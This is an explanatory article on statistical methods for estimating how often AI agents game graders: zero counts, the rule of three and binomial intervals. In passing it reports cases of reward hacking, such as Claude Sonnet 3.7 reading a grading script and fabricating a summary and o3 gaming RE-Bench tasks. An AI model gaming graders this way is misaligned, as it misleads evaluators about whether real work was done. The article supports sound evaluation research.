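# Estimating rare gaming by AI agents: sample sizes, confidence intervals and counts of zero

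## Runs, counts and the rate behind them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and reading files until it submits a result. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring what they submit, usually with an automatic grader. Agents sometimes get a high score by exploiting the grader or a flaw in the task, without doing the actual work. How often this happens matters for a tester's other measurements. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated the length of software task, in human working time, at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

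GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough for METR to notice. An agent that cheats rarely is a harder case. Suppose a tester gives an agent 50 tasks, one attempt each, reads every transcript and finds no cheating. If the agent then does a thousand more tasks of the same sort, how many will it cheat on?

The 50 attempts don't show that the agent never games. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because drug trials often report that no patient suffered some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless. It recommends asking how many patients the trial followed and for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. Both questions apply to agents, and the first has a fairly exact answer.

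### What the tester is counting

Gaming here means scoring well by exploiting the task or its grader instead of doing what was asked. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) describe a small, clear case in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave agents a set of office-type tasks, each described in its own text file, and told them that a loose automatic check would look for an answer to every task in the right format. One of the files, which should have held an article to summarise, was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, noticed this, read the grading script, and made up a summary. The summary scored well because it had the right format.

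They define specification gaming as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. METR says "cheating", while Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses the most common name, reward hacking. The terms mostly cover the same cases but differ on borderline ones. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a post from June 2025, includes in its count runs in which OpenAI's o3 wrote code to read an answer file that wasn't there, though one can reasonably say that nothing was exploited in those runs. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, a language model gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks a first suspicious step, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. The number of cases depends on the score at which an attempt counts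 as gaming, so testers have to set that threshold before they count.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to submission. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A task family is a group of tasks built on the same template or environment.

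These units matter when comparing published rates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests agents on games with known loopholes, counts by "trajectory", meaning one or more games played in a row by an agent that remembers the earlier ones. A trajectory counts as hacked if the agent hacks any game in it. An agent that hacks one game in fifty will have a much higher rate per trajectory than per game if each trajectory contains ten games.

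The gaming rate, p, is the probability that a run drawn from a stated set of tasks contains gaming. It depends on the agent's circumstances as well as the agent itself. METR suspects that the prompts in the surrounding software and the exact wording of the task instructions affect it, so a tester who changes either may be measuring a different p.

### The share and the rate

The tester observes the share x/n, the number of runs with gaming divided by the total number of runs. In the invented evaluation that is 0/50. This share describes only those 50 runs, while p describes the process that produced them and will produce any later runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmark scores. He treats the questions in a test as if they were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population, so the average score on the test is only an estimate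 of the average over that population.

How far can the two lie apart? The standard tool is the binomial model, which factories have long used for faulty goods. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, applies it to the number of defective items in a random sample, with p as the chance that any one item is defective. Put "run with gaming" for "defective item" and the probability of exactly x cases in n runs is

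P(x cases) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n runs are the bad ones. Take an agent whose true rate is 2% and give it 50 runs. It will show no case 36% of the time, one case 37% of the time, two cases 19% of the time and three cases 6% of the time. So one tester may report 0% and another 6%, for the same agent on the same kind of task, and neither has made a mistake.

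For a count of zero, this formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. A single run is free of gaming with probability 1 − p, and each further independent run multiplies the chance of seeing no gaming by 1 − p.

| True gaming rate p | Chance of no case in 50 runs | Gamed runs to expect in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 10 |
| 2% | 36% | 20 |
| 5% | 8% | 50 |

An agent that games one run in a hundred will, more often than not, show no gaming in the 50-task evaluation. Even an agent that games one run in twenty will show none about one time in thirteen. Rates this low occur in practice. METR found that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large suite of software tasks, and added that it may have missed some. At 0.7%, fifty runs will include no gaming about 70% of the time.

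The 36% in the table is the chance of a clean record if the rate is 2%. This is easily confused with the chance that the rate is 2% given a clean record, which also depends on what one believed about the agent beforehand.

### Two assumptions

The multiplication works only if the runs are independent, meaning that once you know p, knowing the outcome of one run doesn't help you predict another. The most common violation is repeated runs of the same task, which tend to turn out alike. Runs of fifty different tasks can also be dependent if the tasks come from a handful of templates, because a loophole in a template is present in every task built on it.

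The model also assumes that all runs share one rate, which is not literally true for agents. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, o3 eventually gamed every run METR generated, and gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. Rates of ordinary success also vary between tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

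The binomial model still describes the count correctly when gaming rates differ between tasks, provided the tester draws the tasks at random from a large pool and runs each once. Suppose the agent always games 2% of the tasks in the pool and never games the rest. Each draw then has a 2% chance of picking a task the agent games, so the chance of seeing no gaming in 50 draws is 36%, as in the table. Here p is the average rate over the pool, although no single task has that rate.

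Suppose instead that the tester has a fixed list of 50 tasks, and the agent always games one of them and never games the rest. The average rate is again 2%, but a tester who runs the whole list can't get a clean record. When rates differ between the tasks on a fixed list, (1 − p)^n overstates the chance of seeing no gaming, so the formula is cautious for a claim about that list alone. But few people want a claim about the list alone. The question was about the next thousand runs, and real test suites are seldom random draws from the work an agent will do later. Miller himself calls his larger population hypothetical. I think this is a small worry when the new tasks closely resemble the old ones and a serious one when they don't.

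### What a 95% confidence interval claims

A confidence interval reverses the calculation from a known rate to an unknown count, using a known count to estimate an unknown rate. Miller gives the usual formula for a sizeable count, which is the share x/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of (x/n)(1 − x/n)/n. Thirty gamed runs in a hundred give 30%, with an interval from about 21% to 39%. For 0 in 50, the same formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Rare gaming therefore calls for other methods, although "95%" means the same thing in all of them.

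A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives this definition, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The share of samples in which the interval contains the true value is called the procedure's coverage. Because the 95% describes the procedure, it does not mean that a particular interval, say 21% to 39%, has a 95% probability of containing p.

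Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show that a confidence level can differ from the chance that a particular interval is right. The procedure estimates an average from two measurements. If the first is larger than the second, the interval contains every number; otherwise it is empty. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure because it is right half the time, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the average. Neyman himself denied that the stated percentage applies to an interval once the data are in. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, nevertheless found this misreading in every population that researchers have tested, including people with long experience.

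Researchers disagree about what one may say instead. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, allow a weaker reading, that the values inside the interval are more compatible with the data than those outside, provided that the statistical model is correct. Morey and colleagues doubt even that an interval collects the reasonable values, and they point to procedures that can exclude almost all of them. For a plain count of gamed runs, the weaker reading is fairly safe because one can build the interval from the kind of calculation in the table, by keeping only the rates under which a count like the observed one would not be surprising.

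Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is correct only if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including those about how the data were collected and which results the analyst chose to report. Runs that were not independent, or transcripts in which the reviewer overlooked cases, violate these assumptions, but an interval computed from them is still labelled "95%". They also warn against treating an interval as a forecast. Under ideal conditions, with two equally precise studies of the same quantity, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time. So an interval for p is not an interval for the share of runs with gaming in the next batch, which has chance variation of its own.

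When gaming is rare, the upper end of the interval is the part that matters, and there are two ways to set it. A one-sided 95% upper bound allows up to a 5% chance that the bound is too low. A two-sided 95% interval splits that 5% evenly, with 2.5% for an upper limit that is too low and 2.5% for a lower limit that is too high. Scholz, a statistician at the University of Washington, shows in a set of notes that two bounds combined this way cover the true value at least 95% of the time, and typically more often for binomial counts.

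The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval changes the upper limit. If the true rate were 6%, fifty runs would show no gaming 4.5% of the time. That is below the 5% cutoff for the one-sided bound, which therefore excludes 6%, but above the 2.5% cutoff for the two-sided interval, which includes it. With no gaming in fifty runs, the upper limit is a little under 6% for the one-sided bound and a little over 7% for the two-sided interval. The rule of three, a shortcut for counts of zero, approximates the one-sided limit as 3/50. In engineering course notes, Maghsoodloo (2015) recommends the one-sided form for quantities whose ideal value is zero, such as failure rates, and the rate of gaming fits that description. Either form is defensible, but a bound is hard to compare with others unless it is labelled one-sided or two-sided.

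### Why there are so few runs

More runs would help, because (1 − p)^n shrinks quickly. At a rate of 2%, 200 clean runs in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. But agent evaluations tend to be small. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports results on five agent benchmarks, four of them with one run per task. One of those four, GDPval, had 201 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as having 89 tasks with five attempts each, or 445 runs per agent. SWE-Marathon has 1,300 runs, but on only 20 tasks.

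Part of the reason is time. The five-benchmark comparison allowed an agent up to an hour per task on one benchmark and up to six hours and forty minutes on another. Cost is another reason, since a single pass through a software benchmark costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them would take a human eight hours or more.

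Someone then has to check the transcripts, and this may be the tightest limit on estimating rare gaming. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 169 transcripts of research agents that contained gaming. The median transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was the offending command. They had to plant the gaming in 128 of the 169 because agents rarely gamed when their instructions forbade it and the natural cases covered only a few types. Language models can do some of the reading, but not reliably. The best model they tested scored about 65 out of 100 at identifying the offending commands, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

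People therefore still do much of the work. METR launches six runs per task, about a thousand in all, which in theory takes a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several human reviewers go through every run that a model, a keyword search or a colleague has flagged. Flagging can also miss cases. In its 2025 work, METR compared two ways of finding suspect runs on the same set of runs by an older Claude model. One looked for abnormally high scores, and the other had a language model read the transcripts. Together they found five real cases, of which the score check found three and the language model found four.

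## What a count of zero allows one to conclude

Fifty runs with no gaming are consistent with a gaming rate of 2%, but they make some higher rates hard to believe. If the true rate were 10%, only about one in 200 fifty-run evaluations would show no gaming. The one-sided 95% upper bound lies between these two rates, at the rate that gives exactly a 5% chance of seeing no gaming in fifty runs. It can be found with a few lines of algebra, provided that the runs are independent and the transcript reviewers missed no gaming.

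### From (1 − p)^n to 3/n

Set the chance of seeing no case in n runs equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 runs this gives 5.8%. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same expression for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied.

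The bound is a 95% bound because, whatever the agent's true rate, at most 5% of evaluations will produce both a count of zero and a bound that is too low. If the true rate is 5.8% or less, the bound is correct. If the true rate is higher, the bound is too low whenever the count is zero, but fewer than 5% of evaluations at that rate end with a count of zero.

After fifty clean runs, no method can report an upper limit lower than 5.8% if its limits must fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. A method that reported 4%, for example, would fail too often for an agent that games 5% of its runs. Such an agent has fifty clean runs 7.7% of the time, and each time the reported limit would be below the true rate. The same argument rules out any other limit under 5.8%.

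The shortcut, known as the rule of three, comes from taking logarithms of the first equation, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n comes from using a one-sided 95% bound. In general, the numerator is −ln of the error allowed at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper limit after a count of zero is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), as given in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). The shortcut then becomes −ln(0.025)/n, or about 3.69/n. The numerator is 4.61 for a one-sided 99% bound and 2.30 for a one-sided 90% bound.

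| Clean runs | One-sided 95%, exact | Rule of three | Two-sided 95%, exact upper limit | One-sided 99%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.37% | 0.46% |

The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs. To get the one-sided bound below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 clean runs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates this figure for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text.

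### How doctors came to use the rule

Researchers discussed the problem before the rule had its name. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), a review of how to read drug-safety evidence, cites a 1975 letter by Rümke to the *New England Journal of Medicine* on what follows from the statement that no side effects were observed. Most later writers cite *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its examples of a zero count include a surgeon's still-perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality.

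One of their cases concerns the contrast agents that radiologists inject before a scan. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells it in detail. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients out of 10,000. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The report is accurate, but it is almost worthless as evidence that the new agent is safer. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. And if the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted.

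Surgeons needed the same lesson a decade later, when keyhole surgery was booming and some were claiming zero mortality or even zero complications in their own series of operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short reminder in the *BMJ*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) examined well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries nevertheless ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which under the rule of three means series of about 750 and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation "the method of choice" on the basis of one such series.

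*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) also derives the rule using Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with an assumption about how likely each rate was beforehand. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the bound is about 3/(n + 1). For the contrast agent, that lowers the bound from 1.80% to 1.79%.

AI researchers have since adopted the rule more or less unchanged. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents operate networks through different kinds of interface, uses it to plan the number of runs. From 3/n, it calculates that claiming one interface leads to damage in fewer than 1% of runs would require a few hundred runs for each combination tested.

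### Where the rule misleads

The approximation 3/n is always too high, because −ln(1 − p) is larger than p. Browne, in one of the two letters in Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, puts the excess at 20% or more of the exact value for fewer than nine trials, 7.8% for twenty, and just over 2% for eighty. With three clean runs the rule gives 100%, where the exact bound is 63%, and with two it gives an impossible 150%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 observations. Browne suggests using 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact value for three or more trials.

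This error hardly matters for agent evaluations, because it is on the cautious side and nobody's view of an agent should depend on whether its bound is 14% or 15%. A spreadsheet with the right formula gives the exact figure. Browne's letter gives the wrong formula, 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which Winkler and colleagues corrected in their reply. For fifty clean runs, Browne's version yields 0.1% instead of 5.8%, because it finds the rate at which a clean record is 95% likely rather than 5% likely.

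A more common confusion is between one-sided and two-sided limits. Eypasch and colleagues and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* both call 3/n the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval", but 3/n is a one-sided limit, and much statistical software gives the two-sided limit by default. Two testers who each find no gaming in the same number of runs can therefore publish upper limits that differ by almost a quarter, both labelled "95%".

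People also mistake the bound for an estimate of the rate. Eypasch and colleagues warn that a small series of operations has a higher upper limit than a large one, but that this does not make the operation riskier. Similarly, if one model has 40 clean runs and another has 400, their upper bounds are 7.2% and 0.75%, and they differ only because the second model was tested more.

Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which using the upper bound as an estimate does harm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of being ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had so far given 0 false positives in 13,000. If one takes that rate to be zero, she is certainly ill. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 instead puts her chance of being ill below 2%, so the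 supposedly cautious figure can make a sick child look healthy. Using what they already knew about such tests, Winkler and colleagues put the chance at about 5%. A tester judging a monitor for gaming that has never raised a false alarm can make the same mistake by using the upper bound as its false-alarm rate and then dismissing its first real catch.

### Why the usual error bars vanish

The textbook interval has zero width when no cases are observed. The standard error depends on the true rate p, which is unknown, so the formula uses the observed share x/n instead. With no cases, this treats p as zero, which makes the standard error zero too. But if an agent actually games 2% of its runs, the standard error over 50 runs is 2 percentage points, even when none of those runs shows gaming. In *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, Jovanovic and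 Zalenski noted that the common approximate methods cannot handle a study without adverse events, and that such studies often report no interval.

Many people who distrust formulas of this kind use the bootstrap instead. The computer draws n results at random from the n observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, and calculates the share of cases in this new sample. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the shares. The spread is informative when the original sample contains some cases, because their number varies between the new samples. But if the original sample is fifty zeros, every new sample is also fifty zeros, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however many times the computer repeats the process.

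Like these two methods, any procedure that takes its margin only from the variation in the sample has no margin when the sample doesn't vary. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a paper on learning systems that must keep their costs under a safety limit, contains a general proof that a positive margin is needed. It compares a safe and an unsafe source of data that can both produce the same unvarying sample. A rule that certifies the safe source after seeing that sample must also certify the unsafe one whenever it produces the same sample. To keep such mistakes rare, the rule needs a positive margin even when the sample shows no variation. The size of that margin depends on 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the permitted error, and this expression is the zero-count bound when δ = 0.05.

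Software prints "0.0% ± 0.0" for a count of zero without a warning, so the result can be mistaken for the most precise measurement in the table.

### Zero in 256, when the truth was one in 70

Testers usually don't know an agent's real gaming rate, so they can't check a bound against it. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) could check a bound against the true rate. They counted successfully completed tasks, not gaming, and the "agent" in this part of their audit was a short program, not a language model, but the arithmetic of a zero count is the same.

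Each task had eight operations. In the version considered here, four of them had to come before the other four, and one step out of turn ended the attempt. The program chose its order at random and never checked which operations were ready. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 576 satisfy the rule, so the program's true chance of success was exactly 1 in 70, or about 1.43%. One would expect three or four successes in 256 attempts, but there were none. The chance of that is (69/70)^256, or about 2.5%.

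Had the researchers not known the true rate, what would they have concluded?

| Method, for 0 successes in 256 attempts | Upper limit | Includes the true 1.43%? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 1.16% | No |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 1.431% | Yes, barely (the truth is 1.429%) |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 1.48% | Yes |

Anand and colleagues report the Wilson interval, a different method for small counts. They acknowledge that they added it after seeing the zeros.

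The one-sided bound was too low even though nobody made a mistake, because a 95% bound can be too low in up to 5% of batches. If the researchers repeated the batch of 256 attempts many times, about one batch in forty would contain no successes. In each of those batches the one-sided bound would be 1.16%, which is too low, and in all the others it would be correct. If the true rate were only just above 1.16%, the bound would be too low in nearly 5% of batches. A laboratory that calculates a one-sided 95% bound for each of a hundred evaluations should expect up to five of them to be too low, and it will not be able to tell which.

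The two-sided interval included the true rate, by two thousandths of a percentage point, only because it is always wider than the one-sided bound, even when the one-sided bound is already right. Its success here therefore doesn't show that it is the better method. A tester who wants fewer failures can use 99% confidence, which here gives a bound of 1.78%, but should decide that before looking at the results.

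The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* makes this a condition of its own zero-count bound, and notes that anyone who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a different procedure. In an extreme case, a tester who discards a batch as soon as a gamed run turns up, and then starts again, will eventually get fifty clean runs in a row from almost any agent.

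The bound can be interpreted without relying on imaginary repetitions. In the second of the two letters, Eddings compares how probable the same data are under different rates. A clean record is certain if the agent never games, and has a probability of 0.05 if it games at exactly the one-sided 95% bound. A clean record therefore supports "never" over that rate by twenty to one, and the ratio is smaller for any lower rate. For a rate of 1% and fifty runs, it is only about 1.7 to one.

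The audit also shows that a count of zero gives little information about where the true rate lies below the upper bound. The random program scored 0 out of 256 in five different arrangements of the task, so all five got the same interval, from 0 to 1.48%, even though the true rates ranged from 1 in 70 down to 1 in 40,320.

Even in a larger sample, a count of zero does not prove that the rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a probability of 0.5% has about a 1 in 150 chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials. The paper recommends replacing "the rate is zero" with "the rate is below ε", where ε is a small tolerance stated beforehand, because data can support such a claim with a known risk of error.

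In the same audit, the bootstrap did badly in a way that is easier to miss than an interval of "0% to 0%". Anand and colleagues also averaged the random program's success rate over four arrangements. In one, every order was permissible, so the program always succeeded. In the other three, it had no successes. The average was 25%, and the bootstrap interval ran from 25.00% to 25.00%, because every resampled batch again had one arrangement with only successes and three with none. The true average was 25.37%. A reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that it included zero counts. The same can happen when an evaluation averages gaming rates over several task families, if the agent always games one family and has not yet gamed the others.

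The confidence interval for a difference between two rates can also shrink to zero width when both counts are zero. In a separate experiment, Anand and colleagues gave 256 of the workflow tasks to a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which completed none. They compared its success under five pairs of conditions, such as short and long chains of operations. Every comparison was 0 out of 128 against 0 out of 128, and every interval for the difference ran from zero to zero. They sensibly conclude that the model was too weak for the tasks to reveal anything. The intervals do not establish that the conditions make no difference, because even if all the runs had been independent, each 0 out of 128 would have been compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%.

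### Empty tails

A count of zero is most misleading at the end of a curve. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how language models react when a tool they rely on fails. The events are again failures that the experimenter arranged, not gaming. The software made the tool fail with a set probability, at eight levels from 20% down to 0.01%, and Mao measured the length of the model's explanation. Mao expected explanations to grow longer as failures became more surprising, then to become much shorter once failures were so rare that the model treated them as noise.

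The experiment had 240 cells, each a combination of model, prompting method, amount of information shown and failure rate. At the three lowest rates, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, each cell had 50 trials, and all 90 of these cells recorded no failures. On a chart, this looked just like the predicted collapse, but it appeared because the models had no failures to explain. At failure rate p, the chance that a cell has no failures in 50 trials is (1 − p)^50, which is 95.1%, 97.5% and 99.5% at these three rates. Mao calls this the empty-tail artifact, and the remedy is to check the number of failures in each cell before interpreting the curve.

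Mao adds that the formula predicts about 28.5, 29.3 and 29.9 empty cells out of 30 at the three rates, close to the 30 out of 30 observed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all cells at a given rate used the same random seed. They shared one schedule of failures, so the 30 cells were in effect one draw. The chance that all 90 cells come up empty is about 92% with three separate schedules, but it would have been about 9% with 90 independent cells, because even rare failures are likely to appear somewhere in 4,500 trials.

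To fill the gap, Mao ran the 90 cells again with exactly one guaranteed failure in each. Where the model had to explain every failure at once, the apparent collapse in explanation length was replaced by a levelling off. Explanations had peaked at an average of 28.4 words when failures occurred 5% of the time, and they averaged between 17.4 and 19.0 words at the three rarest levels. Even this pattern is uncertain, because a regression on 210 individual failures could not distinguish it from a flat line.

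Charts of gaming rates can show the same artifact. If an agent games some of the short tasks in METR's suite and none of the 31 longest, with one run each, a chart will show its gaming falling to zero as tasks get longer, even though the upper bound on its gaming rate for the long tasks is 9.2%.

Multiplying the number of runs by the rate one is worried about gives the expected number of cases. By the rule of three, a zero is surprising at the 5% level only if that number is about three or more. In Mao's rarest cells, the expected number was between 0.005 and 0.05. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalizes this reasoning for tests for harmful outputs. It proves that, with a fixed budget of runs, there is a rate of harm below which a zero result cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem applies to one scoring rule at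 a time. A stricter rule that also counts borderline cases raises the rate of counted cases, perhaps enough for the same budget to be useful.

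## Intervals when a few cases are seen

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, and reviewers find gaming in two of the runs, an observed share of 2%. The textbook interval no longer has zero width, as it would with a count of zero, but it still performs badly on counts this small. Any statistics package can compute intervals by three better methods. All the intervals below are two-sided 95% intervals and assume independent runs.

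### Four intervals for two cases in 100

The textbook interval for x cases in n runs is x/n ± 1.96 · √((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n), also known as the normal approximation or the Wald interval. For 2 cases in 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/100), or 1.4 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 2.7 points, so the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. The formula assumes that observed shares scatter around the true rate in a symmetric bell curve. With rare events they don't, because a count can't fall below zero but can land well above its average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition under which the lower limit is negative. For 100 runs, this happens when the share is above zero but under 3.7%, which means one to three cases.

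Cutting the interval off at zero removes the negative values, but the upper limit of 4.7% is still too low, which is the more serious fault. An agent that games 5.5% of its runs would show two cases or fewer in about 8% of such evaluations. That is too often to rule out 5.5%, but the normal approximation excludes it.

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact zero-count bound to other counts. Its upper limit U is the rate at which two or fewer cases would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit L is the rate at which two or more cases would have that probability:

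Σ (k = 0 to 2) C(100, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(100 − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 2 to 100) C(100, k) · L^k · (1 − L)^(100 − k) = 0.025

Software solves these with the beta distribution, a family of curves over the rates from 0 to 100%. L is the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and U is the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The interval is 0.24% to 7.0%. The upper limit is easy to check by hand. At a rate of 7.04%, the chances of seeing zero, one and two cases are about 0.07%, 0.5% and 1.9%, which add up to 2.5%.

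The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but takes the standard error from the rate under consideration instead of from the observed share. A rate p stays in the interval if the observed share lies within 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) of it. If p is 7%, the standard error is 2.55 points, and 1.96 times that is 5.0 points, which is just the distance from 7% down to 2%. So 7% is the upper limit. Solving for both limits gives

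(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96,

or 0.55% to 7.0%. The midpoint is 3.8%, as if the tester had added nearly two gamed runs and two clean ones to the data.

The last method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior) and updates on the data, which yields the distribution Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), here Beta(3, 99). Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves 0.62% to 7.0%. Given that starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, an interpretation that isn't valid for an ordinary confidence interval.

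| Method | Interval for 2 in 100 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% | Coverage if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.7% to 4.7% | 63% | 87% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.24% to 7.0% | 98% | 98% |
| Wilson | 0.55% to 7.0% | 92% | 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.62% to 7.0% | 92% | 95% |

The last three methods give the same upper limit and differ only in the lower one. A tester who wants to know how common the gaming could be can use any of them.

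### Why the "exact" interval is too wide

A method's coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. At a true rate of 2%, the normal approximation fails mainly because 13% of evaluations show no gaming and so get an interval of 0% to 0%. At a true rate of 1%, this happens in 37% of evaluations.

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact" because its equations use the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains. The coverage of a 95% interval is usually above 95%, and never below it, whatever the true rate.

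The surplus coverage has two causes, both visible at a true rate of 2%. The method allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side. For low counts the risk is zero, because even a count of zero is too common at 2% to exclude that rate. For high counts, the chance of five or more cases is 5.1%, which exceeds 2.5%, so the interval for a count of five must contain 2%. Only counts of six or more exclude it, and the chance of such a count is 1.5%. The total risk of error is therefore 1.5% instead of 5%. Wilson's interval for a count of five excludes 2%, which lowers its coverage to 94.9%.

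Because counts are whole numbers, no ordinary method can give exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. Coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes, which *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) attributes to this discreteness. A method whose lowest coverage is 95% must therefore exceed 95% at other rates. According to *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012), the excess is largest when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%, so it matters for rare gaming, where the rate is close to 0.

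*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* measures how much width the exact interval's coverage guarantee adds. In large samples, the exact interval is on average about 1/n wider than Wilson's, almost regardless of the true rate. At a true rate of 5%, an exact interval with an expected width of 5 percentage points takes 329 runs, around 40 more than a common Bayesian alternative. The paper also shows that each exact limit equals the limit a uniform prior would give with one run removed, a gamed run for the lower limit and a clean run for the upper. For two cases in 100 runs, the lower limit is the uniform-prior limit for one case in 99, and the upper limit is the one for two cases in 99.

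A guarantee of at least 95% coverage matters more when the rate of interest is close to 0. Many statisticians accept coverage that averages 95% over the possible rates, since it tends to drop only close to 0 or 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer, recommends Wilson's interval and describes its coverage as nearly the advertised level for as few as three runs and proportions near 0 or 1. That overstates the coverage, because with three runs and a true rate of 6%, Wilson's interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time. With 100 runs and a true rate of 0.17%, it does so 84% of the time, because a single gamed run raises the lower limit to 0.18%, just above the true rate.

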